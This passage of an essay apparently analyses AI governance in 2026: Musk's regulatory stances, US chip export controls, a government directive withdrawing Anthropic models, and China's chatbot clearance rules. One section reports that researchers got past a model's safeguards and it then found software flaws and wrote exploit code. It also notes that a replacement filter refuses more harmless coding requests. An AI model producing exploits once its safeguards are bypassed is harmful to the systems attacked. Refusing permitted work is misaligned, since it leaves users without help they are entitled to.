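In August, Musk told employees of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought, that humans would inevitably become unable to control AI, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that if nobody can control the technology, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. Musk could answer that the first builder chooses what the system values, even if the builder can't give it orders later. He has argued since 2023 that a truth-seeking AI would want to keep humanity around. But this is a hope about how such a system would behave, and Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 gives reason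 to doubt that xAI can control what its models value.

Less than three weeks after Landymore's article, Amodei published his September essay, and Musk endorsed it within about an hour, writing only "Dario is right". *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported that Altman agreed 90 minutes later and also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Musk made no promises, but xAI joined the voluntary accord of 29 September.

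In November, two months after he endorsed the slowdown, Musk said that xAI's Grok 4.8 was behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so by his own account xAI was still trailing.

### Three readings

Musk may have wanted to hold back whoever was ahead, which would fit the catch-up prediction. He may be afraid of AI, or he may have been fighting OpenAI, which he helped found. The table shows how well each motive explains what he and xAI did.

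| Action | xAI's rank | Holding back the leader | Fear of AI | Rivalry with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for regulation, 2014–2017 | Did not exist | No | Yes | No |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | New company, no model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support for SB 1047, August 2024 | Behind | Poorly | Yes | Partly |
| EU safety chapter, July 2025 | About level with the leader | No | Yes | No |
| Suits against three states, December 2025 to July 2026 | 6 points behind by August 2026 | No | No | No |
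| "Dario is right", September 2026 | 6 points behind in August | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rapid building, 2023–2026 | From nothing to near the front, then behind | Yes | Only if others would not stop | Yes |

The idea that Musk supports limits to help xAI catch up best fits the letter, since xAI could have used the six months to hire and build. It also fits the 2026 endorsement, when a slowdown at the frontier would have given xAI time to close the gap. It fits less well with his support for SB 1047, because the bill would have covered xAI, which was about to become one of the heaviest users of computation. It also doesn't explain why xAI accepted the EU's safety chapter when it had almost caught up. Even the 2026 endorsement is less clear-cut, because Anthropic rents chips from Musk and may need fewer of them if it slows down.

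Musk's rivalry with OpenAI is real. He left its board in 2018 after a struggle over control, sued it in February 2024, withdrew that suit in June and filed another in August. He endorsed SB 1047 three weeks after the second filing and five days after OpenAI had opposed the bill. The timing is suggestive, but if he only wanted to hurt OpenAI, he had easier ways than supporting a law that would also bind his own company. On 12 September 2026 he agreed with Anthropic's Amodei, and Altman took the same side that day. Musk's agreement may also have embarrassed Altman, because Amodei's main example of danger was an incident with OpenAI's agents. The former Tesla executive Jon McNeill says in Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* (2026) that the relationship is "so broken" that Altman does the opposite of whatever Musk does. This is a claim about Altman's motives rather than Musk's, and it doesn't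 fit with Altman taking Musk's side on 12 September.

Fear of AI best explains Musk's support for limits on it, and there is good evidence of that fear from before he had any AI company to protect. In October 2014, before OpenAI existed, he called AI probably the biggest threat to human existence and suggested national or international oversight. In 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter. In July 2017, almost six years before xAI was founded, he urged American state governors to regulate AI before it caused harm.

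Musk could have feared AI and still gone from 10,000 chips to 100,000 in about a year and a half. In Roussel and colleagues' model, losing control has to be far worse for a laggard to pause alone than for it to accept a mutual pause. A laggard whose fear lies between the two thresholds should call for a mutual pause but keep building until everyone stops. Musk said much the same when he presented xAI in 2023.

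That defence justifies how fast xAI built, but not its carelessness. Someone who races because he fears a catastrophe has every reason to test his own models at least as thoroughly as his rivals do, and publishing Grok 4's safety report on time would hardly have set xAI back against them.

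## The United States: restraint for rivals and for itself

Musk kept building because he expected his rivals to, and American officials give a similar reason for refusing a pause, saying that China would keep building. They can also slow China down, because American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has decided which of those chips China may buy. The US government asked far less of its own developers until June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

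| Year | Imposed on others | Imposed at home |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Nothing binding on models |
| 2023 | Tighter chip rules, from October | A duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, from October |
| 2024 | Limits on the fast memory that AI chips need, from December | The same duty |
| 2025 | Worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights, from January until its withdrawal in May; some chip sales to China again from the summer | No federal reporting duty after 20 January; an order against state AI laws in December |
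| 2026 | Licences for better chips to China, from January | Voluntary review of new models, from June; a 19-day withdrawal of two Anthropic models; 13 days of limited access to an OpenAI model |

### Chips and model weights

The Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

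312 × 16 = 4,992,

just over the limit of 4,800 that the department set in October 2022. But the rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed that link to 400 and went on selling to China. When the department dropped the link test a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which had a much lower score.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Sales to China |
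|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 | Legal until October 2023, because of its slower link |
| H20 | 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, and again under licence from that summer |
| H200 | 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 | Possible under licence from January 2026 |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | Above the ceiling of January 2026 |

The Trump administration reopened H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, for 25 percent. A January rule allowed licences for chips with a performance score below 21,000, as long as China received no more than half the volume that went to American customers. In nine months the administration had gone from blocking the H20 to licensing a chip with almost seven times its score.

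White House adviser David Sacks defended such sales on commercial grounds. He argued that if American companies stayed away, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei would take their customers and the world would build its AI on Chinese technology. This is a coherent idea of leadership, but it equates the lead with market share and means accepting that the sales will help China train better models.

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration had issued a "diffusion rule" that limited exports of AI chips and model weights. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, but most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, were limited by default to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027. The rule also required a licence to send the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to most countries, but it exempted open-weight models. A customer in Delhi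 could still have used a closed American model over the internet, because the licence requirement for models applied only to their weights.

The AI Diffusion Rule also limited exports to Poland, which was hardly a rival, and its licence requirement for model weights would have burdened American developers themselves. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

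### A reporting duty and its repeal

The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. A company training a model above it had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests, but could then continue. The same model could therefore have required a licence abroad when it required only a report at home.

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, which the duty would probably have covered. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for removing barriers to innovation and made "dominance in this global race" its main goal (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). But the plan also proposed that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, which was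 a small precedent for the events of June 2026.

States had passed their own AI laws, and developers had lobbied for and against them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to list the "onerous" ones, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the result depended on judges and Congress. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the removal of state AI laws "a distant goal" in spring 2026. In early June, the law firm Pillsbury noted a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

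Until then, the administration's main effort at home had been to remove limits on American developers, including limits that other American governments had set.

### Paris and the United Nations

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and safe AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The declaration set no enforceable limits, so signing it would not have weakened the United States' position in the AI race. The refusal is therefore better evidence of the administration's attitude to safety talks than of how a leading state would respond to a binding limit.

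Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, went further at the UN Security Council that September, rejecting all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Taken literally, this rules out even a worldwide freeze that would keep the United States ahead, which a leader would accept according to the freeze prediction. But this was only a speech, and nobody had offered such a freeze. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, although the panel's job was to write reports.

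The administration doesn't object to international checks in principle. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump proposed to the General Assembly an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

### Would a moratorium hand China the lead?

In May 2025, when an interviewer asked Vance about a pause, he asked whether China would pause too. If it didn't, he warned, Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A month later, Sacks estimated that China was only three to six months behind. If he was right, a six-month American pause could use up the whole lead, and nothing would oblige China to wait afterwards.

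Others extended the argument to much milder measures. Senator Ted Cruz used it against what he called European-style regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied it to safety research itself, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Trump called off the signing of an AI order on 21 May 2026, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

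The argument against stopping alone is good, but it doesn't apply to all of these limits. A reporting duty adds some paperwork and hardly slows a developer down. Vance's question applies only if China carries on, so it doesn't address what the United States should do if China agreed to stop and outsiders could verify it. An official could reasonably answer that nobody knows how to verify such a pause well enough. That would be a reason to work on verification, but the administration has mostly used the argument against stopping alone to end the discussion.

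Law professors Arbel and Tokson think the race is largely imaginary. AI development has no finish line like the Moon landing that ended the space race. The United States would win only a temporary lead unless it used its advantage to conquer or permanently disable China. They also don't expect lasting economic dominance, because customers can easily switch models.

They also argue that discoveries leak, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. It disclosed little about how o1 worked, but competitors could see from the model's success that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Anthropic has traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers that were apparently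 using the answers to train their own systems.

If so, a moratorium would slow China too. Using the figures in Gan's example, a six-month halt would shrink a six-month US lead but not put China ahead, and the official case against a moratorium would be overstated.

But the United States still held its lead at the end of 2025 despite leaks. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies stay hard to copy for decades, such as the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those machines are among the things that export controls keep from China. Their argument therefore undermines the case for racing to the next model much more than the case for chip controls.

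They are less convincing on AI that improves itself. They concede that it could produce a lasting lead but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. In support, they write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire US grid has, but it actually added about a third as much. The self-improvement that Amodei reported four months later makes a lead more valuable than they allowed. It also makes loss of control, their greatest worry about racing, more likely.

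### Nineteen days in June

The administration's own policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking capabilities. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government up to 90 days with such a model, though some in the industry wanted 14.

The version Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, allows 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers of those models may then give the government early access and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. The order is voluntary throughout, and under Section 3(c) nothing in it authorises a "mandatory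 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that Trump couldn't have created such a requirement by order anyway, because it would have needed a basis in a statute.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, an export control directive. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

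The government didn't publish the directive. Just Security's analysis tentatively traces it to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. The directive cut foreign customers off altogether, whereas the diffusion rule, which the administration had dismissed as a burden on innovation, would have let them use a closed model over the internet.

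A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had got past Fable's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws for them and written code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending itself, and the government may have had concerns it did not disclose. But if the tests are right, the directive withheld an ability that anyone could get from other models.

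Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests one reason Anthropic was so accommodating: it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could turn its products off.

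In its 12 June statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

Before making GPT-5.6 generally available, OpenAI released it on 26 June to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not government approval of each customer. It judged that the model fell short of the hacking ability it classes as critical. The company complied but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after talks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent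 that Altman described as a "collaborative back and forth" in a CNBC interview covered by Fortune (2026).

### Permission without a licence

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He had explained why in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The administration decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public, as a licensing agency would. He argues that after what happened to Anthropic, every request carries an implicit threat.

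People on the right reached the same conclusion. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted, when the June order was signed, that it would in practice make approval compulsory.

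No published American rule makes developers ask permission before a release, so this isn't strictly licensing. The directive of 12 June was binding, but it applied to one company's models and came after their release. OpenAI agreed to a request. Fear of a similar directive can't fully explain its cooperation, because Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) found that the company was already working with the administration on the release before the directive.

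Still, Conner is mostly right about the effect. A developer with customers around the world knows that the Commerce Department can cut off most of them within hours, so releasing a powerful model against the department's wishes would be reckless, whatever Section 3(c) provides. By July, both leading American developers had waited for an official's approval before selling their best model to the public.

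In some ways this is worse for a developer than an ordinary licensing law, which has published criteria and some way to appeal. A president could hold back one company's model and clear a competitor's, and Conner gives the example of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This doesn't prove that the June directive was retaliation, and Conner accepts that another administration might have done the same for good reasons.

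The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had read it but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. In October, Conner could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. Small firms that cannot read the framework cannot budget for complying with it.

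### A leader that restrains only its rivals

Under Biden, the United States came fairly close to restraining only its rivals. It required licences for chips going to China and only reports from its own developers. But the reporting requirement was binding, and the diffusion rule would have restricted friendly countries and American exporters as well as China.

Trump's first year back in office fits much less well with the idea of a leader trying to keep its lead. Such a leader might remove the reporting duty at home, as the administration did, but the administration also let its main rival, China, buy better chips. A government that wanted above all to hold China back would have blocked H200 sales there. Both decisions reflected a dislike of rules that cost American companies sales, whether at home or abroad.

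The directive of June 2026 can be read as a return to restraining foreigners. Its terms left American citizens free to use both models, and if Anthropic had been able to verify users' citizenship, only the rest of the world would have lost access. When the government partly relented, it allowed American organisations access first. But this reading doesn't explain the limits on GPT-5.6, which kept the model from nearly every American company as well.

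Washington restrained its leading developers, and no Chinese developer had to wait with them. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and benefit Chinese rivals, which is the administration's own argument against a moratorium. This one-sided restraint appears to contradict the catch-up prediction.

The sacrifice was small, though. The government delayed sales but not research, so both companies could keep using the models internally and training the next ones. Even if the delays had also stopped research, the 19-day delay would have equaled about a fifth of the three-month lead that Raschka measured in December, and the 13-day delay about a seventh. The June measures don't show that the United States would accept a limit on training, which would put its lead at risk.

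These changes in US policy count against the rank-change prediction, because the United States was ahead of China both when Trump revoked the reporting duty in January 2025 and when his administration began deciding who could use new models. The technology had changed in the meantime. Mythos could break into computer systems well enough to frighten officials who had come to office promising to leave AI alone.

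## China: binding rules at home, refusal of a slowdown abroad

When the US government first made an American developer withdraw a model, Chinese companies had for almost three years needed official clearance to open a chatbot to the public. Yet in September 2026 China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with a warning against "fearmongering". The two positions can be reconciled because China's domestic rules mostly concern what a model may tell the public, whereas Amodei wanted to limit how quickly models become more capable.

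### Clearance before release

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, prevent discrimination, and keep out content that threatens state power or departs from "core socialist values". Article 17 also requires providers to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator if their service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any public chatbot.

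The company first tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, together with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there also test the model, then pass the file to Beijing. Once the service is on the regulator's list, the company can open it to the public. An app that uses a model already on the list needs only a simpler registration.

A technical standard of February 2024 sets out what the assessment should look for. It lists 31 risks, of which eight concern political and other forbidden content and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main tests of the model's answers are:

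- Of at least 1,000 sampled questions, the model must answer 90 percent acceptably.
- Of at least 300 questions that it should refuse, it must refuse 95 percent.
- Of at least 300 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions, and still pass. The third test stops companies from avoiding risk by making a model refuse to answer any questions about China's history or political system. None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to design a weapon or escape its operator's control.

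Chinese law calls this procedure a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence, because companies have to wait for clearance before a public launch. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later, when the first group of services got clearance. The rules were unfinished for much of that time. By the end of 2024 the regulator had cleared 302 services, so the procedure has not limited the market to a few favoured companies.

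China in effect requires a license to release a model to the public, but it has no similar requirement for training one. The measures exempt research and internal use and contain no compute threshold, so a company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and use it privately to build the next one without filing anything under them. Amodei's proposed law would cover both the training and the private use.

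Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, observes in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that regulators turned their attention in 2026 from what AI says to what it does. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion on liability, analysed in Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (2026). The provider of a software model is liable for harm only if it is at fault. But the official commentary raises the duty of care as systems become more autonomous, and the standard for robots is stricter.

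China still has no general AI law, though the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group calls China's demands on the underlying models modest. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, expects more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

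China's domestic rules complicate American officials' argument that regulation would give China the lead, since Chinese chatbots had to wait for a regulator's review and American ones did not. But they don't prove that such a review is harmless, because China trailed throughout and nobody knows how its developers would have done without the rules.

### An equal right to develop

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The initiative says all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that plainly covers the chip controls. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test systems according to their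 risk, but it proposes no limit on capability.

An equal right to develop AI is compatible with a limit that binds everyone, but it is much harder to reconcile with a limit that keeps today's leaders ahead or that a few leading countries design for the rest.

The same idea appears in the action plan that China presented in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan aimed at American dominance. China's plan promises to support countries, "especially the Global South", in developing AI suited to their own conditions, according to the translation in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025*.

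A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the organisation's founding agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*). The ministry expects the organisation to align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Those standards could one day cover safety, but the ministry did not mention any power to stop a model.

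Xi told the Shanghai conference the next day that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (DW). He objected to the "overstretching" of national security, which Fortune links to American technology restrictions. He recommitted China to open-source AI, which also has commercial advantages. Schaefer sees it as a chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology while cheap, open American models are scarce.

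The speech also contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's collection. She doubts that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

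### September 2026

China's commerce ministry made its best-known complaint of that month on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay came out. It rejected American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling US models, which means training their own models on those models' answers. The statement in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) describes distillation as common practice, accuses Washington of pursuing a "computing power monopoly", and threatens countermeasures. Stan wrongly presents the statement as a reply to Amodei's essay, though the article Stan cites, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), gives the correct order.

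The foreign ministry replied on 14 September, when its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that countries should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). In the reported remarks, he did not say whether China would slow down if everyone else did.

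The state-run newspaper Global Times went into more detail, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the paper that Amodei contradicted himself by saying that global pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to deprive China of chips, computing power and models. Xiang had a point, since Amodei wrote openly that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Amodei could answer that he wants the larger lead to allow for more caution, but that gives China little reason to help.

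Other critics doubted that the Americans would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," the telecom analyst Ma Jihua said in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. The suspicion was reasonable in September, but Ma's further claim that no company would slow down now looks wrong. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next training run, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

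On the day Guo spoke, the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued the third edition of its AI safety framework under the internet regulator's guidance (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The previous editions came out in 2024 and 2025, and the new one runs to more than a hundred pages in two languages, so it can't have been a response to an essay published two days earlier. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of its progress. Amodei gives nearly the same reason for wanting a slowdown.

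But the framework is nonbinding guidance, and it also makes innovation the "first priority". China's policymakers agree with part of Amodei's assessment of the problem but do not accept his proposed solution. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, sees more common ground between them and Amodei than people might assume.

### A channel without a definition

Trump and Xi had both rejected an AI slowdown before they met in Washington on 24 September, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Altman had suggested that the two could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president.

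According to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the leaders agreed to two much smaller steps: talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and a channel through which each government can contact the other about serious AI incidents. Neither government explained what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. Wu (2026) notes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that China's statement confirmed the channel and the November date.

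Such a channel doesn't limit what either country can do, though it could help stop an accident from becoming a military crisis. It resembles the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both deals address dangers that exist regardless of who has the better model, and neither requires China to accept being behind in AI.

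Follow-up has been slow, and by early December it was unclear whether the new arrangements were working. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng apparently did not meet again on the subject at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

### "Development is paramount"

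Two days after Amodei and Altman published their November essays, Chinese experts discussed them at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The South China Morning Post reported the discussion on 3 December, and both Kanchwala and Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, rely on that report. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hold AI back "because of one concern or another".

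Kanchwala's headline calls the speakers "Chinese leaders", which overstates their role. Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI, so officials probably listen to him, but he doesn't make policy. He would also make an exception and restrict systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own objectives. This overlaps with Amodei's opposition to full recursive self-improvement.

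The difference is when the restriction would begin. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, a rule that applies only to systems already able to rewrite their own goals could come too late. Gao's exception would then lead towards the broader restrictions he opposes, because a regulator would have to test or slow earlier models, most of which would turn out to be harmless.

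Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should determine the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Amodei had used the same comparison in June. Aviation authorities must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, so the comparison supports requiring permission before release more than it supports reporting incidents afterwards.

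Not everyone at the Hong Kong forum put development first. According to Xinhua, Harry Shum, who chairs the university's council, said that the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do, and that general principles had to become clear laws and responsibilities.

Some Chinese scientists have gone much further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the pause letter in 2023. In March 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Castillo and Chan report that the minister of state security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, but his ministry's idea of security is broad and includes many things that would not worry Zeng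 or Yao.

### What Chinese developers have done

Zhipu, a Beijing developer now also known as Z.ai, was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The pledge is stricter on paper than the 2023 measures because it covers development as well as release, but it is voluntary. METR's 2025 comparison of published safety policies covered twelve companies, none of them Chinese.

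In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a voluntary domestic pledge with similar aims, including safety tests before release.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement.

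That is a modest sacrifice, but Moonshot made it at the right time, before publishing weights it can't withdraw. Its motives may have been partly commercial, since a model that is less capable of hacking is easier to sell in the United States. The previous model, Kimi K3, had alarmed American policymakers in July, amid talk of a ban on Chinese models.

### Behind, or shut out?

China may have refused a slowdown because it is behind and a slowdown would keep it there, which fits the freeze prediction. It may instead have objected to the terms. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described China's question to Castillo and Chan: if the United States wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

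The official replies fit the second explanation better. The foreign ministry complained about confrontation and the commerce ministry about monopoly, and neither defended a right to build AI as fast as possible. Gao's remarks fit the first explanation better, since he objected to slowing development in general. But he was answering an essay that again supported tighter chip controls, so he was not judging a slowdown separately from those controls.

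The two explanations also interact, as Roussel and colleagues' model shows. Suppose chip controls add 0.15 to the leader's advantage, with the other values unchanged. The table gives the laggard's chance of winning under a mutual pause, then the value of C, the harm from losing control, above which the laggard would accept the pause.

| Leader's advantage | Without chip controls | With chip controls |
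|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38 percent; C = 2.22 | 12 percent; C = 3.56 |
| 0.20 | 12 percent; C = 3.56 | 3 percent; C = 4.03 |

Chip controls do more harm to a close competitor, which loses most of its chance of winning, than to a distant one, which would probably finish second anyway. If China is as close as its own commentators believe, the controls could be the larger obstacle. Qi cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models are only 2.7 percent better, and Shen, in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, reports an estimate from the summer of 2026 that China was "100 days behind". Raschka's figure in December was about the same.

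Neither explanation accounts for why Trump, whose country was ahead, refused the slowdown too. Both governments also expect AI to bring economic growth. China's latest five-year plan makes AI adoption central to development, and local governments attract AI companies with money and cheaper rent. China might therefore refuse a slowdown even if it were ahead.

As the gap narrowed, Chinese officials began to talk more about safety. Lu argues that they treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as the models approached the frontier. She suggests that a country seeking to lead globally has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. The model also predicts some softening, since a laggard at 0.05 accepts a mutual pause at a lower C than one at 0.20. But Washington's stance shifted in the same months even though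 the US kept its rank, so fear of the technology could explain both shifts.

China's response to an offer of a verified, mutual limit without new chip controls would distinguish between these explanations, but no American government has made such an offer. Beijing hasn't proposed such a limit either, although it could have proposed one to the organisation it founded in Shanghai.

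## Developing countries and the demand for access

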